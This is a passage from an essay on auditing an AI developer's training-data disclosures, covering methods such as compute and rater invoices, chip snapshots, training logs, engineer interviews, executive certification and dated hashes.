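For pretraining at a leading company, an auditor will have to rely mostly on ordinary evidence, as financial auditors do. The most useful records are those the developer didn't write. The firm that supplied the raters has its own invoices and its own copy of the preference data, and a cloud provider knows how many hours of computing the developer bought. If the declared corpus accounts for much less computing than that, the auditor can ask what the rest was for, although failed runs and experiments will explain some of it. This check finds only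 large gaps. It would miss the four gigabytes of preference data in the earlier example, which are about a billion tokens, or 0.01% of a pretraining corpus of 10 trillion.

Chips could one day provide a similar record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that each chip could occasionally save a signed snapshot of the part of the model in its memory, or a hash of it, and rates this as achievable in one to five years. The developer would then have to show that its training transcript describes the run that produced those snapshots, for instance by repeating segments of the training in a data centre that both sides trust.

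The developer's own logs are weaker evidence because the developer can edit them, but editing them convincingly is difficult. Training programs number their steps and record the loss, the learning rate and the source of each batch. To hide a dataset, the developer would have to remove it from all of these, and from storage records, code history and engineers' messages, with many chances to make a mistake. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach found gaps in OpenAI's transcripts in much the same way. An auditor should ask for the logs early.

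Interviews can help the auditor decide which logs to request. The auditor could separately ask several engineers to list the datasets used in a training stage before showing them the developer's official list. A mismatch may only mean that someone forgot, but it gives the auditor a dataset to look up in the logs. The method fails if the developer chooses who may talk, and is less useful if the developer can restrict what the auditor publishes from the interviews, as OpenAI can with Apollo.

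A senior executive could also sign a statement that the list of datasets is complete. American law requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. The European Commission can fine developers for misleading information only when they give it in response to the Commission's own requests, so these fines would not cover a voluntary audit. An independent auditor would need similar penalties in its contract, such as a fixed payment from the developer and the right to publish the breach.

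Penalties deter developers from lying only if the lie might be discovered. A dated hash can help expose a lie, even though it can't prove that the corpus was complete. If a former employee or a lawsuit later reveals that the developer trained on the hidden fine-tuning dataset, anyone with the full set of hashes can check whether the developer declared it at the time. Without the hash, the developer could claim that it had handed over the wrong folder by mistake.
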